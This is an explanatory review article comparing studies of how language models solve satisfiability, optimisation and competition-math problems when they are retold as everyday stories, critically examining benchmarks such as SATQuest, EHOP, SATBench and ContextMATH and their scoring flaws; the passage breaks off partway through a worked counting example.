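Each bracket is a *clause*. An *assignment* sets each variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if at least one item in each clause is true. The last clause forces x3 to be false. The first clause then rules out x2 being true while x1 is false, and the second rules out the reverse, so x1 and x2 must have the same value. The third clause rules out both being false, so the only solution is x1 true, x2 true and x3 false, written 110.

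Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but each extra variable doubles the number, and 16 variables have 65,536. Programs called SAT solvers rule out large groups of assignments at once and can handle formulas with thousands of variables. If a language model proposes an assignment, a program can check whether it makes every clause true, which works even when there are several correct answers. If the model answers that no assignment works, a solver can search until it finds one or has excluded them all.

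This makes the answer key very reliable for the formula. It is reliable for a story only if the story states the same clauses.

### One formula in four formats

SATQuest has 140 pairs of formulas, ten for each number of variables from 3 to 16, with four times as many clauses as variables. In each pair, one formula is satisfiable and the other is a nearly identical one that isn't. There are five tasks:

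- decide whether a formula is satisfiable (a model must be right about both formulas in the pair)
- find an assignment that satisfies it
- satisfy as many clauses as possible
- find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable
- find a minimal set of clauses that already contradict each other

Every formula comes in four formats. This is the first clause of the example in each:

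| Format | First clause |
|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 |
| DIMACS, the usual input format for solvers | 1 -2 3 0 |
| Story | Aquila wants: crunchy chocolate comet, chewy maple moon, crunchy ginger nebula |
| Dual story | Aquila dislikes: chewy chocolate comet + crunchy maple moon + chewy ginger nebula |

In DIMACS, a minus sign means "not" and a zero ends each clause. In the stories, a chef bakes each kind of cookie either crunchy (true) or chewy (false), and each friend stands for one clause.

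OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy, 56%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 42% and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, with 40%. The models generally did best with mathematical notation, then DIMACS, and worst with the two stories. o3-mini's accuracy was fairly stable across the formats, while that of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply outside mathematical notation.

World knowledge can't explain this ordering, because nobody has beliefs about which cookies Aquila prefers. In that respect the content is like nonsense, even though the words are familiar.

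### Losing points without a story

The DIMACS results show that a format can be hard without any narrative. The DIMACS version is shorter than the mathematical one, but when the task was to find an assignment, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 9% lower with DIMACS and QwQ-32B's was 10% lower. If these are percentage points, they amount to about 13 and 14 of the 140 formulas, in a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain. If SATQuest had compared only mathematical notation with the stories, readers could easily have attributed the whole difference to the everyday content.

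Zhao and colleagues found some of the causes in the models' written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B usually worked directly on the rows of numbers, and they sometimes treated a clause as if all its items had to be true. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had set variable 6 to false and still had to satisfy the clause "-2 -9 6". It concluded that variables 2 and 9 must both be false, when one would have been enough. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't produce long reasoning before answering, sometimes translated the rows into mathematical notation first. They did worse overall, but their scores depended less on the format.

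DIMACS may be hard not only because it is unfamiliar but also because the solver has to remember that the spaces mean "or", whereas mathematical notation puts an "or" sign between every two items. A fairer test of familiarity would use an invented notation that marks every "or" just as clearly.

The technical vocabulary may also be unfamiliar to models. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) points out that "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are fairly rare in the text that models learn from. SATQuest's cookie stories still use such terms, ending with a request for "a satisfying assignment for the formula".

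### The same formulas as graphs and packing problems

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, July 2026) provides more evidence about changing a problem's form without turning it into a story. Each pair in its "matched-pair evaluation" consists of an unsatisfiable formula and a satisfiable one made from it by a single edit, such as adding or removing a "not". The pairs are not formal and everyday versions of the same problem. There are 70 pairs for each number of variables.

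A model's *accurate differentiation rate* is the share of pairs in which it judges both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a rate of 0, and random guessing gives a rate of about 0.25. GPT-5's rate was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50 variables, where it finished only about 20% of the runs.

Zhang, Chen and Chen then converted the formulas into two other kinds of problem. One is *vertex cover*, where the task is to choose a limited number of nodes in a network so that every connection touches at least one of them. The other involves packing objects into a three-dimensional space.

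| | Vertex cover | 3D packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| Formula answer correct when the two differed | 73% | 53% |

Even without a story, GPT-5's rate with 25 variables fell from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on vertex cover, which is hardly better than guessing.

Still, the conversion makes the problem bigger, so this drop isn't purely an effect of form. The standard conversion creates two nodes for each variable and three for each clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 nodes. The agreement figures are also weaker evidence of consistent reasoning than they seem, because many of the models tended to call everything satisfiable, and a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself on every problem.

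### Does "happy if" state a clause?

SATQuest's conversion procedure preserves the logic only if the reader interprets the stories generously. In the first story, a friend is happy *if* she gets at least one cookie she wants. This doesn't specify what happens when the clause is false, so a friend who gets nothing she wants might be happy anyway. A strictly literal reader could conclude that everyone might be happy whatever the chef bakes, even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

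The dual story has the same gap. A friend is unhappy *only if* the chef bakes every cookie in her disliked combination. It follows that she isn't unhappy when at least one is missing, but it doesn't follow that the full combination makes her unhappy. For either story to match the formula, the reader has to take the condition as "if and only if".

Most people would probably do so without noticing. The gap also matters less when the task is to find an assignment, because a chef who wants to *guarantee* that everyone is happy has to satisfy every clause. But the printed prompt never states this goal. Its instructions are to find a satisfying assignment for "the formula", although the story doesn't contain one, and to write the answer as a string of ones and zeros. They don't explain whether crunchy or chewy counts as 1, so a solver who chose chewy as 1 would solve the example correctly, write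 001, and be marked wrong.

One example in the paper's main text is wrong. The dual story for the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" should reverse each item, since Alice can be unhappy only when all three are false, but the example leaves them unchanged. The fuller prompts in the appendix reverse them correctly, so this may be only a slip in the paper.

The stories are still solvable in practice despite these flaws, because o3-mini did about as well on them as on the other formats. It must usually have guessed what they meant. Weaker models may have been worse at guessing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other phrasings.

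### Training on notation doesn't carry over to stories

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on SATQuest by rewarding them for answers that passed the solver's check. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B found a satisfying assignment, averaged over eight runs:

| Training | Mathematical notation | Story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Mathematical notation | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| Story | 12.0% | 11.3% |
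| Both | 64.4% | 10.5% |

Training on notation made the model more than five times as accurate on notation, but its accuracy on stories fell to about one formula in 140. The rewording gap grew from 8.5 points to 70.2. A smaller model trained on notation improved very little on DIMACS, so the poor transfer isn't specific to stories.

The model trained on stories still reached only 11.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weak narrative reasoning in the original model. A model that rarely solves a story rarely gets a reward, so it has little to learn from. The missing explanation of crunchy and chewy is probably not the reason, because a model trained on stories gets a reward only when it uses the right convention and should therefore learn that convention.

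Training on either notation or stories raised the model's score on DeepMind Mathematics, a separate test, from 75.7% to about 79%.

### Ordering from a menu

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), found no clear difference in scores between formulas and stories. It tested GPT-4 Turbo on 3-SAT, in which every clause has three items. In the everyday version, each variable is a dish that a group can order or not, and each clause is one person's preferences. For example, "Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie" stands for "nachos or ratatouille or not pie".

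The story isn't very realistic, because Jay counts as satisfied whenever there is no pie, even if there is nothing he likes. But this rule is explicit in the prompt, as are the requirement to satisfy everyone and the answer to give if that is impossible. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the goal as it does with the cookies.

The formal version was a list of numbers, much like DIMACS, with an explanation that "or" connects the items in each clause. GPT-4 Turbo did not do significantly better on either version. In both, it struggled most when there were about 4.3 clauses per variable. As this ratio rises, random formulas go from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable. Near 4.3, the two outcomes are about equally likely, and solvers also take the longest. GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 10% of the formulas in this range.

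Scores that low leave little room for a story to reduce them further. The formal score may also understate GPT-4 Turbo's ability, because when given the bare formula, the model often suggested passing it to a solver or described a method without carrying it out. If it did this less often with the menu, the story could have made the problem harder even though the scores were equal.

That effect was probably small, though. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu problems into formulas for a solver, and accuracy rose to about 100%. The model could clearly find the clauses in the story, but it couldn't search for an assignment.

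Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, repeated the menu test with newer models. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than the others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On formulas, its written reasoning looked like a solver's search. It tried a value, followed the consequences and went back when it reached a contradiction. On menus, its search was less organized, and it had trouble turning people's preferences into clauses. This fits R1's lower scores on SATQuest's stories, but the evidence comes from reading examples of its reasoning, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy R1 lost on menus.

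### SATBench and its missing baseline

The stories in *SATBench* are more varied. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent a setting for each formula and turn its clauses into conditions. In one puzzle, three musicians each choose whether to perform jazz, rock, both or neither, and one condition is that either Carol does not perform rock or Bob performs jazz. The 2,100 puzzles average 21 clauses and 555 words.

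GPT-4o first compared each condition with its clause. Then a model translated the whole puzzle back into a formula, and a solver checked whether its satisfiability matched the original's. This second check misses any mistake that doesn't change satisfiability. Finally, people reviewed 100 puzzles and found all the settings sound and 97% of the translations accurate. One error changed "if Dr. Brown is assigned project 0, he is also assigned project 1" to "if he is *not* assigned project 0, he is assigned project 1".

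The prompt also contains a warning that the setting adds no rules and that the choices are independent. Without it, a reader might assume that Dr. Brown can work on only one project, which could change the answer.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 89.4% overall, but scored 65.0% on the hardest unsatisfiable puzzles, those with 31 to 50 clauses. GPT-4o correctly answered 81.1% of the hardest satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% of the hardest unsatisfiable ones. A model that ignored the conditions and answered "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time would get the same scores.

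A model can correctly answer "satisfiable" without finding a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labeled 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but its reasoning contained a valid assignment for only 46.1%.

Wei and colleagues didn't test the models on the bare formulas, so we can't calculate a rewording gap from these results or tell whether the stories made the problems harder. Adding that test should be fairly easy, since every puzzle has a formula behind it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) already uses these formulas to generate step-by-step solutions for training.

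### Plain sentences and detective stories

Es-sebbani and colleagues made the clearest comparison by wording the same 2-SAT formulas in several ways. In 2-SAT, each clause has at most two items. It is easier than 3-SAT because a solver can follow chains of implications from one clause to the next without much trial and error.

Accuracy was similar across their six templates, which included a direct statement of the logic and versions about teams, party guests, room lights and locked doors. In the other versions, a language model turned each clause into a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, and accuracy fell by about 25 points. Detective stories were the hardest. A sentence that puts Ann on the blue team or Ben on the red team has everyday content but states its "or" explicitly, while a detective story may convey the same choice only through clues.

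Some of the 25 points may have causes other than this difficulty. Es-sebbani and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong, and longer stories may have led to more of them. Small translation errors also add up. If 1% of paragraphs misstated their clause and still passed the checker, about 40% of stories with 50 clauses would contain at least one error. When a contradiction depends on one long chain of clauses, changing a single clause can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

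### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Formal version | Everyday version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues (2024) | Lists of numbers | Menu, with the rule spelled out | None significant |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematical notation | Cookies, with the goal left unclear | Stories harder, but o3-mini fairly stable |
| Es-sebbani and colleagues | Direct statement of the logic | Teams, lights and doors, from templates | Little |
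| Es-sebbani and colleagues | Template sentences | Spy, heist and detective paragraphs | Stories about 25 points harder |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored too low on hard formulas for its score to fall much further, while o3-mini was apparently good enough to handle any of SATQuest's formats. The largest losses in SATQuest came from models between these extremes, which could solve many formulas in their most familiar notation.

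Formula size explains less, because the menu problems had at most 10 variables, compared with 16 in SATQuest, but up to 110 clauses, compared with 64.

The wording probably matters most, including the wording of the formal version. The 2024 menu study compared its story with lists of numbers, the kind of format that lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in SATQuest. The menu might have looked harder if it had been compared with mathematical notation. Stories that kept each clause visible and explained the rules lowered scores little or not at all, while those that hid the clauses in prose lowered them the most. All the models in these story comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 might find the clauses even in a detective story.

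## Optimisation problems dressed as parties, lemonade stands and seating plans

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best solution that meets all the conditions, while a satisfiability problem requires only a solution that meets them. Duchnowski and colleagues built a set of optimisation problems called EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems) and concluded that standard language models often recite known solutions when they appear to reason. The everyday versions lowered most scores, but usually by only a few points. Losses were much larger when the researchers changed a rule of the problem, and when GPT-4o had to write code.

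One of EHOP's three textbook problems is graph coloring, in which connected nodes need different colors and the goal is to use as few as possible. The other two are:

- *Knapsack*: choose items with the highest total value without going over a weight limit.
- *Traveling salesman*: find the shortest round trip that visits every city once.

All three are NP-hard, and no known method solves every large instance quickly. EHOP's instances are small, with 4 to 9 nodes or cities, or 4 to 24 items.

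Each problem has three everyday versions. The coloring stories are about separating students from their friends, inviting exes to different birthday parties, and putting taekwondo opponents in different warm-up rooms. In the knapsack stories, someone chooses sights in Paris, party decorations, or customers' offers at a lemonade stand. The traveling salesman stories are about ordering daily tasks, varying an exercise routine, and seating diplomats at a round table to minimize tension between neighbors.

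### Four versions with the same answer

A program generated the instances, and exact solvers computed the best answers. Besides the ordinary texts, the researchers wrote an *inverted* form of each, in which the rule is reversed. Here is one small coloring instance in four versions:

| | Ordinary rule | Inverted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Connections: 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4. Connected nodes need different colors. | Connections: 1–2, 3–4. Unconnected nodes need different colors. |
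| Students | Friendships: 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4. Friends need different groups. | Friendships: 1–2, 3–4. Students who aren't friends need different groups. |

The best answer is always to put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, because the inverted version lists exactly the connections missing from the ordinary one.

In inverted knapsack, the goal is to choose the items with the *lowest* total value that still reach a minimum weight. The minimum is set so that the best choice is whatever the ordinary solution leaves out. In inverted traveling salesman, the goal is to find the *longest* trip, and each distance is subtracted from a constant. In one four-city example the constant is 19, so 8 miles becomes 11. A round trip has four legs, so a trip of length L becomes 76 − L, and the shortest trip (30 miles) becomes the longest (46 miles).

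Duchnowski and colleagues also tried to keep the prompts similar in length, and they rule out length as an explanation for their results. But their own word counts match well only for knapsack. With 24 items, the textbook prompt has 418 words and the stories have 355 to 431. For traveling salesman with nine cities, the textbook prompt has 394 words and the stories have 497 to 602. Everyday wording also lowered standard models' scores least on knapsack, so length may have contributed to the results.

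### How much the stories cost

An answer counts as correct only if it is optimal. The table shows accuracy on the textbook version and then average accuracy on the three stories, for 150 random instances of each problem. In the first three rows, the prompt included a worked example in the same version. In the last three, the model had to write Python code for an exact solver.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
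|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring, worked example | 60.0 → 55.3 | 52.0 → 32.4 | 54.7 → 53.3 |
| Knapsack, worked example | 50.0 → 47.8 | 37.3 → 32.9 | 36.7 → 34.7 |
| Traveling salesman, worked example | 37.3 → 28.2 | 25.3 → 17.3 | 27.3 → 21.8 |
| Coloring, solver code | 56.0 → 12.2 | 14.0 → 34.7 | 12.0 → 17.6 |
| Knapsack, solver code | 89.3 → 81.8 | 51.3 → 50.4 | 45.3 → 38.4 |
| Traveling salesman, solver code | 86.0 → 48.9 | 15.3 → 3.8 | 13.3 → 18.0 |

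With a worked example, GPT-4o's rewording gaps were 4.7, 2.2 and 9.1 points. With solver code they were 43.8, 7.5 and 37.1.

Two further prompts bring the number of comparisons to 36. Accuracy was lower on the stories in 32 of them, and the median loss was 5.5 points. According to the paper, losses on the everyday and inverted versions often exceeded 20 points. Losses that large occurred only twice with everyday wording and ordinary rules, both times when GPT-4o was writing solver code, but 14 times with textbook wording and inverted rules.

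The pattern is weaker on a second set of instances, chosen because simple "greedy" rules, such as always going to the nearest unvisited city, fail on them. In this set, the stories were easier in 14 of 36 comparisons, including 7 of the 12 for knapsack. Duchnowski and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as knapsack being purely numerical, but don't settle on one. Many scores in this set were also too low for a story to reduce them much.

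### Turning a story into solver code

Wording affected GPT-4o more when it wrote code for a solver than when it solved the problem itself, even though with a solver it only had to state the problem correctly and didn't have to search for the best solution.

This is partly because GPT-4o's code crashed on 98.7% of the instances of one coloring story. But leaving that story out would only reduce the gap from 43.8 points to 38. In the other two stories, about half of GPT-4o's answers were valid but used too many groups, compared with 14% in the textbook version. An exact solver finds the best solution to whatever program it receives, so these programs probably didn't correctly state the goal of using as few groups as possible.

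The programming format also made a big difference. When the researchers repeated the test with the LP format, a plain listing of a goal and its constraints, GPT-4o's gap on coloring was only 8 points. On knapsack, it solved 98.7% of the textbook problems and at least 99.3% of the problems in each story setting. It could clearly extract the problem from the knapsack stories, and some of its trouble with the coloring stories must have come from writing Python. Llama's gain on the coloring stories is also related to code, because its programs crashed on 46.7% of the textbook instances and less often on each of the stories.

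Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, found clearer signs that models rely on known problems. They had GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 write solver code for ten standard benchmark problems and Sudoku. Claude 4 modelled all 11 correctly from the original descriptions, but no model managed more than 8 after the researchers changed the setting. All three could still handle Sudoku when it became a puzzle about queens in different garments, but they failed on a car production problem reworded as one about assembling knapsacks with accessories, treating the number to produce as a single total instead of a separate number for each type.

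The original description is about equally vague on that point, yet none of the models made this mistake with cars, probably because they filled in the missing detail from what they had learned about the car problem. That also means the new text may be underspecified, so it's hard to count this mistake against the models.

When Pellegrino and Mauro also added distracting text, the best result fell to 5 of 11. Some of that drop is answer drift, because the added text included a company's wish to "maximise" how much each knapsack can hold, and a model that then tries to maximise something is following the text.

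Errors in answer keys are a wider problem in this area. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports top scores ranging from 97.3% on simple problems to 31.1% on retail problems with many interacting constraints, but it also cites error rates of 15% to 54% in benchmark answers. EHOP avoids such errors by computing the answers before adding the stories.

### Does naming the problem help?

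DeepSeek-R1 often works out which textbook problem a story is based on. Duchnowski and colleagues searched its written reasoning for the problem's name or a closely related term and found one about 70% of the time. When R1 solved the problems without code, it named the traveling salesman problem in 97% of the textbook prompts but only 46% of the stories. Everyday wording also lowered its score most on this problem, by 12.0 points.

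That suggests recognition helps, but the solver results don't fit that explanation. When writing code, R1 named knapsack for 86% of the textbook prompts and 51% of the stories, but solved slightly more of the stories. A model may recognize a problem without naming it, or mention a name only to reject it.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o with a hint that the problem resembled graph coloring, knapsack or traveling salesman. They used one story for each problem and two kinds of prompt, which gave six comparisons. They conclude that the gap mostly persisted. The textbook version stayed ahead in four of the comparisons, but in two of those it led by only 3.3 and 0.7 points.

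The hint made the most difference to solver code for graph coloring. GPT-4o had solved at most 26% of any coloring story without the hint, but it solved 62.7% of the student story with it, more than the 48.0% it solved in the textbook version with the same hint. We would expect this if GPT-4o knew a standard program for graph coloring but didn't apply it to the student story. On traveling salesman, though, the hint left a gap of 42.6 points. On knapsack with a worked example, the gap disappeared largely because the hint lowered the textbook score from 50.0% to 34.0%.

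### Familiar words with an unfamiliar rule

The inverted versions show what happens when the problem is no longer the well-known one. The inverted textbook prompt for coloring is as long as the ordinary one and uses almost the same words, so neither length nor everyday content can explain a difference between them. Here are the scores on coloring:

| | Ordinary, textbook | Ordinary, stories | Inverted, textbook | Inverted, stories |
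|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, worked example | 60.0% | 55.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 38.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 77.3% | 77.6% | 34.7% | 40.4% |

On coloring problems, R1 lost 2.9 points when the wording changed and 62.0 when the rule changed. The large drop was specific to coloring. Inverting the rule lowered R1's score by 6.7 points on traveling salesman and raised it by 4.6 on knapsack.

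With the inverted rule, all three models found the stories easier than the textbook version. R1's rewording gap was −43.1 points. One possible explanation is that the models recognise the problem from its textbook wording and recite the standard method, which is now wrong.

Duchnowski and colleagues looked for this mistake by checking how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. They found 10% with a worked example and 16% with solver code, and concluded that the difficulty is more than misreading a word. But these figures are averages over three problems. The shares were 28.6% and 46.5% for coloring, and close to zero for the other two. GPT-4o also solves only about 60% of ordinary coloring problems, so even if it had used the ordinary rule every time, the check would have missed many of those cases because the answers weren't optimal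 under that rule either. Using the ordinary rule could therefore explain a large part of its failures on inverted coloring.

The wording may also be at fault. The textbook prompt requires that "no two unconnected nodes have the same color". If node 1 connects to node 2 and node 2 to node 3, a reader might think that 1 and 3 are connected through 2 and can share a color. They can't, because "unconnected" here means not directly connected. A reader is unlikely to make that mistake about students, because a friend of a friend isn't necessarily a friend.

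### Answers that ran out of room

Many of R1's failures are weak evidence that it couldn't solve the problem. R1 could write about 10,000 tokens per response, including its reasoning. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed attempts made without solver code, and 93 had reached the limit before settling on an answer. R1 tended to go through one possible solution after another and check each step repeatedly.

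On the random traveling salesman problems with the ordinary rule, R1 never gave a wrong route in either version and failed only when its response had no usable answer. So its 12-point loss on the stories probably means it needed more space to reason about them, and a higher limit might have removed the gap.

The knapsack failures are probably unfinished responses too, even though the results list them as wrong answers. If the scoring program treated an empty response as an empty bag, it would have classified the response as valid but poor under the ordinary rule and as too light under the inverted one, which is how R1's textbook failures were classified. Knapsack also accounts for about 30% of R1's failures without solver code. If these were real mistakes, a representative sample of those failures would be very unlikely to include 93% unfinished responses.

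On the textbook version of inverted coloring, by contrast, R1 gave a wrong answer 49.3% of the time and no usable answer only 12.7% of the time. Qwen3's thinking mode, which had an even lower limit of about 4,000 tokens, scored similarly, but all its failures were responses without a usable answer, mostly because it didn't finish.

### Reciting or reasoning?

Standard models usually did better on the textbook version, as Duchnowski and colleagues predicted for models that recite. But a model that usually reasons correctly would also do better on the textbook version if it made a few more mistakes when it had more text to read.

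People might show the same gap. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, describes EHOP's rewordings as a kind of test outside a model's usual domain and notes that there are no human scores for comparison. If people also found the seating plan harder than the list of cities, a 9-point gap would be weak evidence of recitation.

Inverted coloring is better evidence, because a model that only had trouble with long or unfamiliar text should not do worse on the short textbook version than on the story. But a model can apply a standard method too readily and still reason correctly in other cases. R1 solved 81.1% of the inverted coloring stories, which would be hard to do by repeating solutions to the ordinary problem.

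### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published EHOP results for the strongest models of 2026. In the closest later test, *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worded the same traveling salesman instances as a delivery job, a routing task, and a search for a "shortest Hamiltonian tour". DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy stayed stable across the three. But a delivery driver visiting cities is nearly as familiar as the textbook problem, so this result doesn't show how the model would do on a story about seating diplomats at a table.

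Accuracy fell sharply when Chen and colleagues added simple constraints, for example that the route must use exactly one of two particular roads. The models often left out a constraint, whether they reasoned in text or wrote solver code. This resembles EHOP's finding that a new rule can lower scores more than new wording does. However, extra constraints also give the model more to keep track of, which EHOP's inverted rules don't.

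Newer models can solve many small everyday optimization problems without a solver. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 43 kinds of optimization problem told as everyday scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash did best, finding the optimal solution to 91.6% of the small instances and 60.9% of the large ones. The study had no textbook versions to compare these scores with. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph problems, compares different ways of presenting a problem. Presentation mattered most for capable models that still made many mistakes, and somewhat for the strongest reasoning models tested.

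In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paired NP-complete problems, such as coloring a graph with three colors, with similar problems that have fast solutions, such as coloring it with two. A language model disguised each problem as an everyday story, and twelve models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote programs to solve it. The disguises lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on the easier problems and 19.5 on the NP-complete ones.

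These losses overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the disguises were made to be difficult. The rewriting continued until a panel of four other models had failed, or for up to ten rounds, and it could include misleading clues and irrelevant constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 94.4% of the disguised easier problems, so the disguises can't have lowered its score there by more than 5.6 points. It solved 68.4% of the disguised NP-complete problems.

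## Competition mathematics set in realistic scenarios

ContextMATH, a benchmark that Cao and colleagues published in January 2026, retells competition problems as stories about things like drones, construction sites and energy systems. (The published abstract calls it CORE-MATH.) The problems come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Nearly all of the 61 models tested did worse on the stories than on the original problems. However, some of the stories are flawed, and none of the models is newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025.

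### Adding a scenario and hiding the numbers

Cao and colleagues had o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, write each story, check it and revise it. Three experts with backgrounds in competition mathematics then reviewed the results. Each AIME problem has two everyday versions:

- The *scenario version* gives every number, variable and operation a real-world counterpart and leaves the mathematics alone. These stories average 133 words.
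- The *hidden-values version* also replaces some of the given numbers with small problems. Instead of mentioning 25 indicator lights, for example, a story might mention that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs. The solver has to find the n for which n(n − 1)/2 = 300. These stories average 176 words.

The 262 problems that Cao and colleagues took from MATH-500 have only a scenario version, because some were too simple to hide anything in.

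Only the scenario version isolates the effect of a realistic setting. The version with hidden values also requires more mathematics, and the prompt used to write its stories includes explicit instructions to make the problem harder and add irrelevant details, such as a drone's battery capacity. A model may therefore do worse on these stories even if the everyday setting caused it no difficulty.

Even the scenario version changes a little more than the setting, because its prompt bans mathematical terms and symbols. In one story, 3⁶ and 3⁷ become 729 and 2,187, which removes the hint that both are powers of 3.

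### How much accuracy fell

The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | 2024 original | 2024 scenario | 2024 hidden values | 2025 original | 2025 scenario | 2025 hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
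| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 33.8 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems. On the 2024 scenarios, GPT-5 solved 25 problems instead of 27 in a single run, and this 6.7-point drop could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 28 to 21. The Qwen3 scores are steadier because Cao and colleagues ran each open model 16 times per problem.

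The paper's tables give relative changes in brackets, which can make models with similar point losses look quite different. On the 2024 scenarios, Grok 3's score fell by 46% and DeepSeek-R1's by 25%, but Grok 3 lost 20.0 points (43.3 to 23.3) and R1 lost 23.3.

Cao and colleagues report that the 15 models they class as proprietary lost an average of 13 points on scenarios and 20 on hidden values, while the 46 open models lost 13 and 34. The 34-point loss on hidden values is probably too high, because those stories exist only for AIME, while the average for the original problems seems to include MATH-500, which is much easier. On AIME alone, the 28 open models in the paper's main table lost about 16 points on scenarios and 26 on hidden values.

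To check that the results didn't depend on a few odd stories, Cao and colleagues made two more sets of scenarios for AIME 2024 and tested the proprietary models on them. The 15 models averaged 44.8% over the three sets, compared with 45.1% on the original set. GPT-5 scored 82.2% and R1 again scored 70.0%. So the choice of story matters little on average, although a fault in the writing process could affect all three sets.

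The review process may have favored GPT-5. Reviewers ran each story on GPT-5 and a Gemini model, and if these failed, they checked whether the wording was ambiguous. An ambiguity that misled only R1 or Qwen3 was therefore more likely to remain in the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 26.6 points on the 2025 scenarios, so if it had the same advantage, the advantage didn't help much.

Response limits may also contribute to some models' losses. QwQ-plus, which could write only about 8,000 tokens, lost 30.0 points on the 2024 scenarios. The related open model QwQ-32B, which could write about 32,000 tokens, lost 22.1 points.

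### Bigger models and specialized models

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to the rewording. This is true of the Qwen3 family in relative terms, where the average loss on the AIME scenarios falls from 50% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 19% for the largest, with 32 billion. The pattern mostly disappears when the loss is measured in percentage points. The smallest model lost only about 6 points, because its original score was low, while the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters both lost about 14.

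They also argue that extra training on mathematics improves scores on the original problems but not on the stories. Only one of their two examples supports this. DeepSeek's further-trained version of Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on the originals and the same or lower on every set of AIME stories. The other model, AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, scored between 4 and 10 points higher on the stories than the model it was trained from. Its rewording gap grew because it improved more on the originals, by 20 points on the 2024 problems and about 13 on the 2025 problems.

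### Do remembered answers explain the loss?

AIME problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so models may do worse on reworded problems because they remember the originals. The results allow a rough test of this. DeepSeek released a group of smaller models, trained on R1's output, in January 2025, a month before AIME 2025, so they could have seen the 2024 problems in training but not the 2025 ones. If recall were the main cause, rewording should lower their scores much more on the 2024 problems. Across the six models in the full results, the average drop on scenarios was about 14 points for 2024 and 16 for 2025.

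That is evidence against remembered answers as the main explanation, at least for these models. The models could still be recognizing problems in a looser sense, by recalling a standard method rather than the answer.

### The drone problem

Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem from AIME 2025. It asks for the last three digits of the number of ordered triples of positive integers a, b and c, each at most 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 2,187.

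The hidden-values version turns a, b and c into the step counts of three drones. These must "remain below a certain threshold", which is a power of 3. A count of 250 is allowed but 2,000 isn't, so the threshold must be 729. The sum of the cubes must be a multiple of another power of 3. The solver learns that 8,748 qualifies but 1,458 doesn't, so that power must be 2,187.

Both hidden values are correct, but the story replaces the original problem's "at most" with "below". A drone that takes exactly 729 steps therefore breaks the story's rule, although the original allows 729 steps.

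To see whether this matters, we can count the solutions. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, depending on whether the number itself leaves 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Three cubes can therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if exactly one of the numbers is a multiple of 3 or all three are. That gives three cases:

- Exactly one number is a multiple of 3. It can be in any of three positions and has 243 possible values. One of the other numbers then has 486 possible values, and exactly one value of the last number works. This makes 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
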